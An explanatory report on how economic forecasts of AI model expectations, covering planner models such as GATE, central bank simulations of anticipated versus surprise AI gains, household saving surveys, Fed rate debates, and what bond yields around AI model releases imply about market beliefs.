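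According to *An open-source version of the MANAGE model with a Graphical User Interface*, the World Bank's modeling group builds all its models of this type recursively because development questions are about the medium or long term. That reasoning holds if beliefs affect only the path to the long-run outcome and not the outcome itself. *The MANAGE-WB Applied General Equilibrium Model of the World Bank* (Beyene, Britz and colleagues, 2025) also provides tools for testing how results vary with the inputs. These tools measure the forecaster's uncertainty but do not add uncertainty to the decisions of the model's households and firms.

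The evidence about the AI version is indirect. After the forecast's release in June 2026, Gmyrek, an International Labour Organization researcher who helped adapt the model, wrote in *How to measure the economy-wide impact of AI* that the forecast's full method would appear in a later paper. A United Nations summary of a session on the project describes AI as a bundle of data, software and other intangible capital, which users can combine with different adoption scenarios. Neither account mentions any change to the recursive method.

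Suppose that Polish households' income rises with GDP and that the full 12.1% gain arrives in 2035, nine years after the forecast. Under the permanent income formula that Lucas used, with β = 0.95, the gain is worth 0.95⁹ × 12.1%, or 7.6% of income, today. Households with perfect foresight would want to spend that much more immediately, whereas households in a recursive model spend no more until their income rises.

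Worker mobility matters even more for jobs. The forecast is for 3,000 fewer jobs in 2035 if workers can easily move between sectors and 341,000 fewer if they cannot, according to TVP World's news report *World Bank*. In practice, how many workers move in time depends partly on whether they expect the change, but the forecast treats mobility as an assumption of each scenario.

### One planner who knows the future

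*GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy by the research group Epoch AI, makes the opposite assumption. In the model, spending on chips and research lets AI do more tasks, which raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research. GATE has no single headline forecast because users choose the inputs in an online simulator.

In GATE, a single planner makes every decision, in place of separate households and firms. The planner chooses how much the world saves and how much it invests in computing power, hardware research, software research and other capital, to maximize the value of a typical household's consumption over time. In the baseline version, the planner has perfect foresight and knows exactly how much computing power it will take to automate each share of tasks.

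Foresight is valuable in GATE because building quickly costs extra. Adding I units to a capital stock of K costs

I + a·I² / (2K)

where a measures how expensive it is to hurry. If K is 100 and a is 2, adding 20 units in one year costs 24, while adding 10 units a year for two years costs about 22. A planner who knows that AI will need the capital can start early and pay less. Investors who wait for demand to appear have to choose between rushing and falling behind.

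The planner takes into account all the benefits of research, while a company in a competitive market, even with the same foresight, would capture only part of the benefits of the research it pays for. Epoch AI's researchers think that a planner is a reasonable stand-in for competitive markets but would invest too much in research. Users can therefore turn on a setting that makes research seem less productive to the planner than it really is. The researchers present this setting as a correction for how markets work, but it is also an assumption about beliefs. The planner makes one plan based on the wrong belief and never revises it, even when research pays off better than expected.

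GATE has no wages, interest rates or other prices, so nobody can test its planner's beliefs against real market prices. The GATE paper lists this as a limitation and suggests including markets in a later version.

### How GATE's planner learns

A second optional setting makes the planner uncertain about how much work AI will eventually be able to do. In the baseline, the share of tasks that AI can automate rises with the logarithm of the computing power used to train the largest model, until it reaches 100%. With the uncertainty setting on, the simulation works as follows:

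1. The user gives the planner several possible links between computing power and automation. They all follow the same curve at first, but only one continues to 100%. Suppose that in link A automation stops at 30% of tasks, in link B it stops at 60%, and in link C it never stops.
2. The user chooses how likely the planner thinks each link is, for example 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C.
3. The planner works out how well off households would be under each link, weights the results by these probabilities, and picks the investment plan with the highest average. The plan takes into account that the planner will learn more later.
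4. As training runs grow, the planner sees how many tasks AI can automate. Once the share passes 30%, A cannot be right, and its probability drops to zero.
5. The planner divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.8, so that they add up to one again. B rises to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and C to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The planner then makes a new investment plan.

GATE's planner does Bayesian learning from perfect evidence. It learns nothing until automation reaches 30%, because all three links predict the same results up to that point. Its probabilities jump at 30% and again at 60%, when only C is left. By contrast, people who learn from noisy growth figures shift their beliefs a little every year.

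The researchers expect uncertainty to reduce or delay investment in AI. Suppose a data center is worth building only if it returns at least $120 for every $100 it costs, and that it returns $150 under C, $110 under B and $60 under A. A planner who is certain of C builds it immediately. With the starting probabilities of 0.3 for C, 0.5 for B and 0.2 for A, the average return is $112, so the planner waits. Once A is ruled out, the average rises to $125, and the planner builds. Risk aversion makes the planner more cautious still, because the data center returns the least when AI has stalled and households are poorest and most need the money.

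The planner also has a reason to invest more. It learns only by training larger models, so investment provides information as well as computing power. The researchers think the overall effect is still likely to be lower or later investment.

Part of that effect comes from pessimism rather than uncertainty. The baseline planner is sure that AI will eventually automate all tasks, while the planner in the example expects it to stop, on average, at 66% of them. To measure the effect of uncertainty alone, a user would have to compare the planner in the example with one who is certain that AI will stop at 66%.

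The researchers also assume that the true link between compute and automation always leads to full automation, since they built GATE to study the arrival of AI that can do every task. The planner can learn that AI is better than feared, but not that it has stalled after the world has paid for the data centers, so GATE cannot simulate a bust.

### Models with a switch, and official forecasts

Some economists run the same model under more than one belief rule, as the Chicago Fed and the Bank for International Settlements did in their simulations of an AI boom. FRB/US, a large model of the US economy that Federal Reserve staff use for policy analysis, lets users choose how agents form expectations. Agents can forecast from statistical patterns in past data, or they can have rational expectations, also called model-consistent expectations. Users can also combine the two, for example by giving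 model-consistent expectations only to financial investors.

Suppose a user runs FRB/US on the assumption that AI will speed up productivity growth in five years. With model-consistent expectations, share prices and long-term interest rates react immediately. The mixed setting represents a case where investors expect an AI boom and most households do not.

Official forecasters usually discuss AI in terms of technology and adoption rather than beliefs. In the World Bank's June 2026 *Global Economic Prospects*, Kose and Stamm (2026) attribute much of the disagreement among AI forecasts to a few assumptions, none of which concerns what people expect. These include how many tasks AI affects, how much it improves them, how much of the economy they make up, how quickly and widely firms adopt AI, and whether it gives productivity a single boost or keeps raising its growth rate.

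But beliefs affect some of the items on it, such as the speed of adoption. And whether growth speeds up briefly or permanently matters to households long before the difference shows up in the data. Suppose AI raises annual income by another 1% of today's level each year for five years. If the gains then stop growing, the permanent income formula implies that households should spend 4.3% more today. If the gains keep growing at that pace forever, it implies that they should spend 19% more.

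The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) builds its projections of potential output from labor, capital and total factor productivity (TFP). AI can therefore enter as a change in projected TFP growth, with no statement about who expects it. For long-run studies of tax and spending policy, the CBO has used two models that treat expectations differently. In its Solow-type model, people respond to current conditions much as they have in the past, while in its life-cycle model they plan for the future. What a CBO projection assumes about expectations therefore depends on the method used to produce it.

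The table sorts these forecasts and models by belief rule.

| Forecast or model | Horizon | Headline result | Belief rule | Where to find the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 10 years | TFP up by at most 0.66% | None | Implied by the static economy |
| Korinek and colleagues | To 2030 | GDP up by 1.6%, 8.3% or 32.4% | Present conditions; employers look one month ahead | In the equations for capital and hiring |
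| World Bank, Poland | To 2035 | GDP up by 1.3% to 12.1% | Present conditions, judging by the original MANAGE model | Implied by "recursive-dynamic" |
| *GATE*, baseline | Up to full automation | Depends on the user's inputs | Perfect foresight, one planner | Stated |
| *GATE*, uncertainty setting | Up to full automation | Depends on the user's inputs | Bayesian learning | Stated |
| Chicago Fed | 10-year boom | Interest rate down by 0.75 points or up by 0.5 | Repeated surprises or perfect foresight | Stated |
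| Bank for International Settlements | 10-year boom | Inflation falls or rises at first | Unanticipated or anticipated gains | Stated |
| St. Louis Fed | Gains expected in one year | Output and inflation rise before productivity | News shock | Stated |
| FRB/US | Chosen by the user | No AI forecast of its own | Past patterns or model-consistent | Stated as a setting |

### Questions that reveal the belief rule

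A reader can usually identify the rule without solving the model, by asking a few questions about it.

- Do scenarios with very different futures start out the same? If saving, investment and interest rates in the first year are identical whether AI transforms the economy or barely changes it, the agents are not looking ahead.
- What does this year's investment depend on? If the equation contains only current prices and incomes, investors look only at the present. The words "static" and "recursive-dynamic" are strong hints of this, while "forward-looking" and "intertemporal" point the other way. "General equilibrium" is no help. The OECD's *AI meets trade* (2026), for example, estimates income gains over ten years with a general equilibrium model of many countries, and that label is compatible with any of the rules in the table.
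- When do agents find out about AI, and how much do they learn at once? The Chicago Fed's two runs differ only in this.
- Can agents be wrong? A forecaster who wants to study a bust needs a simulation in which people spend or build in advance and the gains never come. The St. Louis Fed ran one, and GATE's uncertainty setting cannot produce one.
- Whose expectations does the text describe? "Expected gains" often means the gains that the forecaster expects. Survey answers may also be inputs for the technology, as in Korinek and colleagues' model, rather than beliefs that agents act on.
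- If the forecaster chose the speed of adoption, what would firms have to believe to invest that quickly? Only 8.4% of Polish firms used AI in 2025, as TVP World reported, so a forecast of rapid adoption there also needs an account of why the other firms would start paying for it.

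## Household spending, inflation and the timing of AI's gains

Households can save less or borrow more in response to AI years before it changes their pay. A ten-year example shows how much their spending depends on what they expect.

### Spending a raise before it arrives

Suppose a household earns 100 a year for five years and then 110 a year for five more. It can save and borrow at zero interest, and it tries to keep its spending steady, which economists call consumption smoothing. Each year it adds up the income it expects over the rest of the ten years, subtracts what it owes and divides by the number of years left. A household that knows about the raise from the start expects 1,050 in total, so it spends 105 every year. A household that doesn't expect the raise spends 100 a year for the first five years and 110 a year after that.

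| Belief in years 1–5 | Income from year 6 | Spending, years 1–5 | Debt after year 5 | Spending, years 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A raise is certain | 110 | 105 | 25 | 105 |
| No raise | 110 | 100 | 0 | 110 |
| A raise has an even chance | 110 | 102.5 | 12.5 | 107.5 |
| A raise has an even chance | 100 | 102.5 | 12.5 | 97.5 |
| A raise is certain | 100 | 105 | 25 | 95 |

In the last row, the news of a raise turns out to be false. The household's income never changes, but its spending falls by almost 10% in year six because it has to repay what it borrowed against the raise.

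Households may also be slow to believe that a raise they have already received will last. Suppose the household has adaptive expectations and corrects 30% of each forecast error. In year six it earns 110 but expects only 103 a year from then on, so it spends 104.4 that year and 107.7 the next. If AI raised everyone's output and income this way, firms would have more to sell than people wanted to buy, and inflation would fall.

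Many households can't borrow against a future raise, so they spend 100 and then 110 whatever they believe. If half of all households are in this position and the other half foresee the raise, average spending is 102.5 and then 107.5, the same as if everyone thought the raise had a 50% chance of happening. A forecaster therefore can't tell from total spending whether people doubt AI's gains or just can't borrow against them.

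Other households may spend more because investors expect gains from AI, even if the households have no view about AI. If investors expect the extra 10 a year to go to profits instead of wages, share prices rise by 50 today. A household that owns those shares and spreads the gain over ten years spends 105 a year. If the profits never come and the shares lose the 50, it has to cut back to 95. Axios' *Why AI makes central banking tougher* (2026) describes this effect in the US, where the stock market boom is adding to consumer demand and some observers worry that part of the wealth is illusory. The effect is probably much smaller than in the example, since rich people own most shares and spend little of any gain. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic policies for AI*, assume that owners of capital spend about 1% of their wealth gains each year, which would be 0.5 here instead of 5.

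### When everyone expects the raise

A country can behave like the household that foresees its raise if foreigners will lend to it. For five years it imports 5 more than it exports each year, and it repays the debt later. But if every country gets the news at once, they cannot all borrow from one another. Without foreign loans, people can consume only what the economy produces, which is 100 a year until year six.

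If the interest rate stays at zero, everyone tries to spend 105. One household's spending is another's income, so incomes in the first five years also rise to 105, which raises average income over the ten years to 107.5. Everyone then wants to spend 107.5, which raises incomes again, and so on until they all want to spend 110. With rational expectations, demand is therefore 10% above what the economy can normally produce, twice the increase a single household would plan. People who ignore the effect on one another's incomes would stop at 105, as in level-k reasoning. Overtime can meet some of the extra demand, but mostly prices rise.

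The central bank can prevent this by raising the return on saving. Households that value each extra 1% of spending equally will accept spending 100 in year one and 110 in year six if the interest they earn in between, after inflation, adds up to 10%, or about 1.9% a year. The economy therefore gets either higher interest rates or higher inflation years before AI's gains arrive.

### Two paths for inflation

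Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) simulated both beliefs in a multi-industry model of the US economy. Firms buy from other industries, and some produce consumer goods while others produce investment goods such as machinery. The central bank follows a rule that moves its interest rate in response to inflation.

In the model, AI raises TFP growth for ten years. The economists divided this boost among industries using an index that other researchers had built from a survey. Respondents judged which of 52 workplace abilities, such as reading comprehension, each of ten AI applications could help with. The index is highest for finance and insurance and lowest for farming, transportation and warehousing.

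Output, consumption and investment all rise if nobody anticipates the gains. Supply rises faster than demand at first, so inflation falls and the central bank cuts its interest rate. As incomes grow, demand catches up and inflation rises moderately, and Aldasoro and colleagues show that the interest rate ends up above its starting level. If households and firms foresee the gains, inflation rises immediately and investment takes longer to pick up, because households consume more while output has hardly grown. The delay in investment slows growth for a while.

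For the same increase in the economy's overall productivity, output rises about twice as much if AI's gains are in consumer goods as if they are in investment goods. An industry's exposure to AI is a poor predictor of its long-run output growth, which depends more on changes in demand and in the prices of its supplies.

In its 2024 annual report, the BIS considered the unanticipated path more likely because earlier technologies of this kind had lowered inflation at first. That history was a reasonable basis for a guess in 2024, but it is weaker evidence now because investors and firms have reacted to AI long before its gains appeared in productivity statistics. The New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog (2026) reported that demand from AI had been raising prices for two years, notably for memory chips, and that the costs were reaching buyers of consumer electronics.

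The US boom does not match the anticipated path either, because investment in that simulation is slow to pick up, while actual AI investment has surged. One explanation is that investors anticipate the gains and most households don't, a combination that neither simulation includes. Another is that the economists modeled AI as a rise in productivity that happens without anyone having to build data centers first.

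Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation*, also describe a way AI lowers inflation whether or not people anticipate its gains. Displaced workers who lack the skills for the new jobs stay unemployed for longer and spend less. The larger this skills mismatch, the longer AI holds inflation down.

### When the news is false

In the St. Louis Fed simulation, news of a productivity gain four quarters away raises output and inflation immediately, because households spend more in anticipation of higher income and firms invest a little more to prepare. The central bank responds by raising its interest rate.

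The economists ran three versions:

- **The gains arrive on time.** Capacity grows and inflation falls back toward the 2% target, so the central bank can cut rates. Investment keeps growing quickly, since the new technology makes capital more profitable.
- **The gains never arrive.** Growth drops sharply in the fourth quarter, but inflation stays high because the earlier demand pushed prices up and the extra supply never came. The central bank has to keep its rate above normal while growth stagnates.
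- **The gains arrive, but the central bank holds its rate constant throughout.** Output and inflation jump much more at first. Once productivity rises, the natural rate of interest rises too, so an unchanged rate stimulates the economy even more. Inflation stays above target even though the optimists were right.

The false news does more harm here than in the ten-year example, where the household borrowed 25 and had to pay it back. In this case, people who never changed their spending also face higher prices and interest rates.

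When the economists published the simulation in March 2026, US TFP had grown by 1.11% a year since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, slightly less than its historical average of 1.23%. It grew by only 0.32% in the four quarters to the end of 2025. These figures adjust for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. The gains from AI did not seem to have arrived yet, and it was unclear from these figures whether they would come later.

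### Do beliefs change only the path?

In Aldasoro and colleagues' model, beliefs affect the path of inflation but not where it ends up. This result depends on three assumptions.

The result depends partly on how the central bank responds to inflation. In the St. Louis Fed's version with a constant interest rate, inflation stays above target, so the result differs from the other versions for as long as the central bank does nothing. Even after inflation returns to target, prices do not return to their old path unless the central bank later pushes inflation below target. For example, three years of inflation 1 point above target would leave the price level about 3% higher.

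A second assumption is that the economy has time to replace investment lost earlier. Suppose output is 100 and households who foresee AI's gains consume 2 a year that firms would otherwise have invested. After five years, with 5% depreciation, the capital stock is about 9 smaller than it would have been. If capital is worth 3.5 years of output and earns a third of income, output is almost 0.9% lower. The shortage makes new capital more profitable, so firms eventually rebuild it, but a forecast for year six would be wrong by most of a percentage point. This error would matter a lot in a forecast like Acemoglu's, in which TFP rises by a total of 0.66% over ten years.

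The third and most doubtful assumption is that beliefs don't affect the technology. The St. Louis Fed economists think higher interest rates might slow firms' adoption of AI. If that happens, and if the expectation of AI's gains leads the central bank to raise rates, those gains would arrive later.

In Fornaro and Wolf's model, monetary policy can change AI's long-run effect on output. Households are either workers, who spend everything they earn, or capitalists, who save more as they get richer. AI lets firms automate more tasks, which raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43%. If the central bank adjusts interest rates to keep spending high enough for full employment, output eventually rises by 10%. If it keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) at its old level, spending falls as income moves from workers to capitalists. Output then ends up 7% lower, and workers lose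 nearly 12% of their income.

Expectations make this slump worse but do not cause it. The automation is a surprise, after which everyone has perfect foresight. Workers cannot borrow or save, so their beliefs about future wages have no effect. Output falls by the same 7% in a version of the model where investment cannot change, so the shift in income is enough to cause the slump. Beliefs matter through firms' investment. Automation alone would make firms want 7.5% more capital for each unit they sell, but they expect to sell 7% less. These effects cancel out, so firms add no capital, whereas with full employment they would end up with about a fifth more. Their pessimism is accurate because everyone else is holding back too, and it lowers what the economy could produce even if demand recovered.

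### What households say they will do

Household spending can raise inflation early only if people expect higher incomes from AI and save less as a result. Researchers have not tested that whole chain, but three studies examine parts of it.

*Expecting job replacement by GenAI* (Aoki, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,399 full-time employees in the US and 1,726 in Japan, run in May and June 2024, when AI tools were far weaker than today's. The economists told one random group that a well-known study estimated that AI could replace 14% of current jobs, and told another group 47%. Before and after showing these figures, they asked participants what share of jobs they thought AI would replace within one, five and ten years, and what they expected for inflation, investment and growth. Because they assigned the figures at random, they could separate the effect of participants'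 beliefs from other differences between them.

In Japan, people who came to expect 1 percentage point more job replacement also expected higher inflation:

| Horizon | Effect on expected inflation in Japan, points | Effect in the US, points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.26 | −0.07 |
| 5 years | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| 10 years | 0.10 | −0.02 |

None of the US effects is distinguishable from zero. The Japanese one-year estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.14.

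The Japanese numbers look large, but they come from small changes in beliefs. About 70% of respondents did not change their one-year forecast after seeing the information. On average, people closed only 3% of the gap between their own forecast and the figure they saw. The group that saw 47% therefore expected AI to replace only about 1 percentage point more jobs within a year than the group that saw 14%, and expected inflation to be about a quarter of a point higher. These small changes don't justify scaling the estimate up to conclude that someone who expects AI to replace an additional 20% of jobs also expects 5 points more inflation.

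The results also do not show that people expect inflation because AI will make them richer. Aoki and colleagues think Japanese respondents were thinking of investment, since workers in creative jobs, whose inflation forecasts rose the most, also expected more private investment. Expected wages did not change significantly. In the US, people who came to expect more job replacement also expected weaker demand for their own work, which would normally make them more careful with money. The information was about lost jobs, so the experiment tests a different belief from the one in the inflation models, where AI raises productivity and incomes.

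The experiment also gives a reason to think that beliefs may affect the technology. In Japan, 75% of people who saw the 47% figure said they wanted to use AI at work, compared with 70% of those who saw 14%. In the US, the share was 63% in both groups.

Fear of AI should lower household spending, the opposite of the effect of hope. If the household that earns 100 a year sees a 10% chance that AI will halve its income from year six, the fall in expected income alone would lower its spending to 97.5. But it would also save to protect itself against the bad outcome, when every unit of spending would matter more. If it values each 1% change in spending equally, it spends only about 95.6. The extra 1.9 a year is precautionary saving.

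Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026), in *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations*, used a national survey of American workers from December 2024 and December 2025. Between the two dates, the proportion of workers who expected to save a lower share of their earnings next year than this year rose from 11% to 21%. After adjusting for income, age, past saving and other differences, the economists found that workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect to save less.

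This is compatible with precautionary saving. Someone who expects to lose a job within months may expect to live next year on savings built up for that purpose. Others may be too short of money to save more. Among workers who could no longer afford what they had bought a year earlier, 35% expected to save less, compared with 11% of the rest. When Chapleau and colleagues accounted for this, the effect of AI fears became smaller and less certain.

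The link also seems to have weakened. In 2024, worried workers were about 15 percentage points more likely than unworried ones to expect to save less. By 2025 the gap was only about 5 points, because the share of unworried workers who expected to save less had risen by 10 points while the share of worried workers had hardly changed. The survey's wording is another problem. The economists count only income that people neither spend nor invest as saving, so a worried worker who planned to put more money into shares could truthfully have said that they would save less.

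The same survey offers a little evidence on whether optimistic workers are spending AI's gains in advance, and it gives no sign that they are. Workers who expected AI to make them more productive were less likely than others to expect their saving to fall, whereas consumption smoothing predicts that people who expect higher pay will save less now. These workers may already have been getting raises, or expecting them within the year, which would let them spend more and save more at the same time.

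Workers in Luxembourg behaved more as the theory predicts. Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi found in *Threats of AI?* that workers who saw a greater risk from AI and other advanced technology paid more into voluntary pension plans. Their method was meant to separate the effect of perceived risk from other differences between workers. The result came mainly from people in less stable jobs, who usually have less money to spare. This fits poorly with the idea that American workers saved less because they couldn't afford to save more.

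The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. The Luxembourg study looked at pension contributions, while the Boston Fed economists asked how much people planned to save in total over the next year. A worker can pay more into a pension and put less into a bank account, so pension contributions can rise without total saving rising. Neither study measures household consumption, which is what matters for inflation.

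### Does AI justify lower interest rates?

The dispute at the Federal Reserve is partly about which of these beliefs Americans hold. The case for lower rates made by Warsh, now the Fed's chairman, matches what happens in the models when gains arrive that people did not anticipate. Governor Michael Barr argued in 2026 that AI would push rates up, because firms would need capital to exploit it and households expecting higher lifetime earnings might save less. His view of households matches the ten-year example in which people foresee the gains.

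By autumn, it was harder to argue for rate cuts. Rugaber (2026) reported in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* that inflation accelerated in October 2026, and that many of Warsh's colleagues blamed data center construction and signaled support for further rate increases, including at the December meeting. Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, called Warsh's argument a long-run bet at a time when AI was clearly adding to inflation.

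An AI boom can cause high inflation even if households don't foresee AI's gains, because firms build data centers based on their own expected earnings, and those data centers use chips, electricity and skilled labor. A forecaster who took the inflation as evidence of household optimism would predict a sharp fall in consumption if AI disappointed. But if households had not been borrowing against future pay, any fall would come mostly from lost jobs and lower share prices.

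The St. Louis Fed results weaken the case for cutting rates now in expectation of later gains. Holding the rate constant produced lasting inflation even when the gains arrived within a year, and cutting would presumably have produced more. Rates also won't necessarily fall once productivity speeds up. The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, suggests that if the 1990s hold a lesson, it is that real interest rates may have to rise by more than expected inflation falls.

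The best argument for lower rates may differ from Warsh's. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the real interest rate that keeps everyone employed rises at first because firms invest heavily, then falls below its starting level because workers receive a smaller share of income and spend less. Lower rates would be right in that later period. Early on, inflation is higher in the model even though productivity is rising. Automation reduces the demand for workers, so keeping them all employed requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut wages in money terms, so prices have to rise instead. Fornaro and Wolf offer this as a reason to doubt that automation lowers inflation, and the effect doesn't depend on anyone anticipating the gains.

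Widespread fear of job loss could also justify lower interest rates if it made people save more. A central bank would need to know whether people mostly expect AI to raise their incomes or fear that it will reduce them, and the surveys of saving are so far inconclusive.

Warsh acknowledged at a Fed conference on November 16 that expected returns on AI could fall, which would lower share prices and raise unemployment. Rugaber reported that Warsh did not mention inflation. In the St. Louis Fed's scenario in which AI disappoints, inflation stays high after growth stalls, so the central bank cannot cut rates to soften the slump without making inflation worse.

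## What interest rates and capital spending imply about expected AI gains

Surveys give conflicting answers about whether people are saving more or less because of AI. Economists can also infer people's expectations from their behavior, an approach they call revealed preference. For example, if a firm requires a return of at least 15% and pays $100 for a machine that lasts one year, it must expect the machine to bring in at least $115.

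Using a firm's capital spending to infer the gains it expects from AI assumes that the firm acts in its own interest, given what it believes. Predicting AI's actual effects from those beliefs also requires assuming rational expectations, because otherwise the beliefs may be a poor forecast.

To infer a firm's expectations from a purchase, an observer also has to know the firm's other reasons for buying. If the firm would accept a 5% return on a $100 purchase, it needs to expect only $105 back, but an observer can't tell this from the purchase alone. Economists face the same problem when they infer beliefs about AI from interest rates, which also depend on how patient people are, and from capital spending, which also depends on firms' fear of rivals.

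### How expected growth raises interest rates

An extra dollar is worth less to people when they are richer. Economists describe how much less with a number called curvature, γ. If consumption rises by 1%, an extra dollar loses about γ% of its value to the person who gets it. People are also impatient, so they discount next year at a rate ρ. Someone who saves a dollar today gets 1 + r dollars next year, when consumption will have grown by g. Saving the dollar is exactly as good as spending it if

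1 + r = (1 + ρ)·(1 + g)^γ

For small percentages, this is close to

r = ρ + γ·g

The real interest rate therefore equals impatience plus the product of expected growth and curvature. If impatience is 1% and curvature is 1, expected growth of 2% implies a rate of 3%. If people come to expect 6% growth, the rate rises four points to 7%.

The rate on a long-term bond depends on expected average growth over the bond's life. If everyone learns today that growth will rise from 2% to 6% in 15 years, the 30-year rate rises by 2 points immediately and the 10-year rate doesn't change. Long-term rates can therefore reflect expected AI gains that are too distant to affect this year's capital spending.

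Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, applied the rule to AI that raises world growth to 30% a year. With the same impatience and curvature, the real interest rate would be 31%. They argue that fear of AI would also raise rates, because people who think they may not live to spend their savings have less reason to save. Under the rule, a 1% yearly chance of human extinction adds about 1 percentage point to the rate, just as an extra point of impatience would.

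They prefer interest rates to share prices as a measure of expectations. Faster growth raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them, so share prices could rise or fall. The company that develops the technology may also not be listed on a stock exchange.

Chow and colleagues point out exceptions to this rule. The rate could stay the same if people cared only about how their consumption compared with their neighbors', or if AI created so many new products that extra money stayed just as valuable to people. Uncertainty also lowers the rate because people save more as a precaution. If the standard deviation of growth is 10 percentage points, uncertainty lowers the rate by about half a point with a curvature of 1 and 4.5 points with a curvature of 3.

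The right curvature is also unknown. Economists usually assume a value between 0.5 and 5, so four extra points of growth could add anywhere from 2 to 20 points to the rate. Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates with professional forecasts of ten-year growth in up to 89 countries. When forecasters raised their growth forecast by 1 point, the real rate rose by about half a point on average. At that pace, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 6% would add about two points to the rate, instead of the four that a curvature of 1 implies. But changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the changes in rates.

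### What the level of interest rates can tell us

Interest rates are hard to interpret because people are uncertain about AI's effects, and a chance of very fast growth has only a limited effect on rates. If AI made everyone so rich that an extra dollar was worth nothing, a bond would be worthless to its owner, as it would be after human extinction. A 50% chance of either outcome within 30 years therefore halves the price of a 30-year bond, which adds only 2.3 percentage points to its yield (the annual return a buyer earns at the current price).

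*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the 30-year yield on inflation-protected US Treasury bonds was 2.7% in May 2026. With impatience of 1% and a curvature of 1, the rule gives expected growth of 1.7% a year for 30 years, which is not a boom. If people instead expect ordinary growth of 1.5%, and the remaining 0.2 points reflect a chance of extinction or unlimited wealth, that chance is about 6% over the 30 years. If people are perfectly patient and expect ordinary growth of only 1%, the chance is about 40%. Both estimates fit the same yield, and economists cannot measure impatience precisely enough to choose between them.

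In the blog post that preceded their paper, Chow and colleagues drew a simpler conclusion from low long-term rates: either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. They assumed that people would save less if they expected transformative AI, which may also be wrong.

### When people save to own the machines

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI replaces all human workers on an unknown future date. Each household then receives a share of the income from AI labor that depends on its wealth on that date. In the main version, a household that is 10% richer than another gets a 10% larger share. Households therefore save more to get ahead of one another, but because they all save equally, they give up consumption without gaining a larger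 share.

The one-year interest rate starts at 9.9% if households believe the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's dates for the arrival of such AI, and at 16.3% if they believe the dates on the forecasting site Metaculus. If wealth doesn't affect anyone's share, the rate is about 3% with either forecast.

In Maresca's model, interest rates rise even though households save more, which would normally lower rates. Only physical capital counts toward a household's share of AI labor, so bonds have to pay much more interest for anyone to want them, but the return on capital falls as households accumulate more of it. If bonds counted as much as capital, the two returns would be equal, and the extra saving would push both down.

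The model also has households save around 80% of output at first, which Maresca calls extreme. It assumes that every household shares the beliefs of people who follow AI closely, though Maresca thinks the average household probably doesn't. The 10–16% range is best read as an illustration of how strong the incentive could be.

A year later, Maresca reached the opposite conclusion with a different model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the interest rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero. Some households own risky assets that AI makes more valuable. The households whose demand sets the price of safe bonds miss out on those gains and may also lose wages, so they save more even as the economy grows.

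### How bond yields moved on AI news

Studying changes in yields avoids part of the measurement problem, because people's patience is unlikely to change in the weeks around a news event. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major AI model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began before the release, possibly because some outsiders had early access.

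To check whether this could be chance, the economists repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. They also corrected for the higher risk of a false alarm when testing many bonds. A change as large as the one they found would occur by chance about 4% of the time over the 15 trading days before and after a release, and 13% of the time over 30 days. A second test, which moved the yield data forward and backward in time, gave 8% and 15%. The evidence of an effect is therefore reasonable for the shorter window but only weak for the longer one.

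Around the time of 17 releases, Metaculus forecasters moved their typical date for general AI closer, and around the time of 13 others they moved it further away. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases but not around the 13. So yields fell when AI progress seemed faster, which is the opposite of what the simple rule predicts if faster progress means faster growth.

Andrews and Farboodi used the fall in interest rates and a simple model with a curvature of 2 to estimate how beliefs changed. In the model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of extinction or unlimited wealth by 0.098 points. The second number is twice the first because, with a curvature of 2, a one-point change in expected growth affects interest rates as much as a two-point change in that probability. Over 30 releases, expected growth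 would have fallen by 1.47 points, most of a normal 2% growth rate. Andrews and Farboodi consider these numbers surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

### What the fall in yields could mean

In an earlier version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi concluded that investors had become less optimistic about growth, less worried about extinction, or both. Lower optimism about growth is hard to reconcile with the large increase in AI investment over the same period, although bond buyers and the companies building data centers may have different expectations.

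Andrews and Farboodi found that ordinary bonds with maturities of nine years or more became more expensive relative to inflation-protected ones. Less fear of extinction cannot fully explain the price changes, because extinction would make both kinds of bond worthless, so a change in its probability should change both prices by the same proportion. Investors also seem to have expected lower inflation in the long run.

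Economists have since proposed ways yields could fall while growth expectations rise. In Maresca's second model, the households that set the price of safe bonds do not share in AI's gains. Ricardo Caballero argues that most of the gains go to rich households, which save a larger share of their wealth and put some of those savings into safe bonds. Both explanations depend on shareholders getting richer when good AI news arrives. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear rise in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's share price around the releases. This counts against both explanations, although share prices are so volatile that a small rise could be impossible to detect.

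Andrews and Farboodi report some contrary evidence. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. Both explanations would predict this difference if open models spread AI's gains more widely, leaving less for rich savers.

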